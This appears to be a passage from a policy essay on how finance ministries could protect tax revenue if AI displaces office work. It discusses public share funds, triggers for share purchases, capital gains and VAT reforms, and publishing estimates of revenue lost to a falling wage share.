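A public fund that buys foreign shares protects better against this risk. If American AI companies took over much of a country's office work, its tax revenue would fall while the fund's shares rose in value. Norway already invests its oil wealth entirely abroad. Many poorer countries have no such savings, and borrowing to buy shares would be dangerous for them, so they would probably depend on international agreements to share tax revenue.

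The Office for Budget Responsibility warns that countries that dominate AI infrastructure could also draw investment away from Britain and push up its borrowing costs. In its October forecast, a rise of one percentage point in interest rates adds about £16 billion a year to borrowing, nearly twice the cost of its scenario in which technology displaces workers.

### What a finance ministry can do now

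Dynan and colleagues favour policies that would be useful in several futures and that a government could expand if the worst one arrived. Their examples are a small, modernised version of the lapsed trade adjustment programme and modest public purchases of shares. They think governments might lose little by being wrong, because workers will go on losing jobs to trade and technology in any case, and a small fund poses little risk. Waiting is particularly dangerous in their fourth scenario, because the people who gain most from AI could become powerful enough to block any later attempt to tax them.

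They also suggest triggers, such as starting to buy shares when capital's share of income passes a set level. I think triggers suit taxes better than share purchases. By the time statisticians had confirmed the shift, share prices would probably have risen already, and the public would pay more for them. A small fund that bought shares steadily from the start would avoid this problem. A tax that waits for a trigger loses only the revenue from the years before it starts.

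Closing the gaps in capital gains tax, keeping better records of who owns private companies and reducing VAT evasion are worth doing even if AI progress slows, because they would still raise money. A full switch from wage taxes to consumption taxes can wait for evidence, but only in countries that already have a system for collecting consumption taxes. Britain, for example, announced a cut in its VAT rate in November 2008 and put it into effect a week later. The United States has no national VAT, so Congress would first have to pass one, and officials would then have to register businesses, set up refunds and train auditors.

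Every finance ministry could also publish, alongside its budget, an estimate of how much revenue it would lose if the wage share fell by five percentage points. At the British rates, the loss would be nearly 1 per cent of GDP, or about £35 billion a year. Ministers could then say which tax they would raise to replace the lost revenue, and how long that would take.
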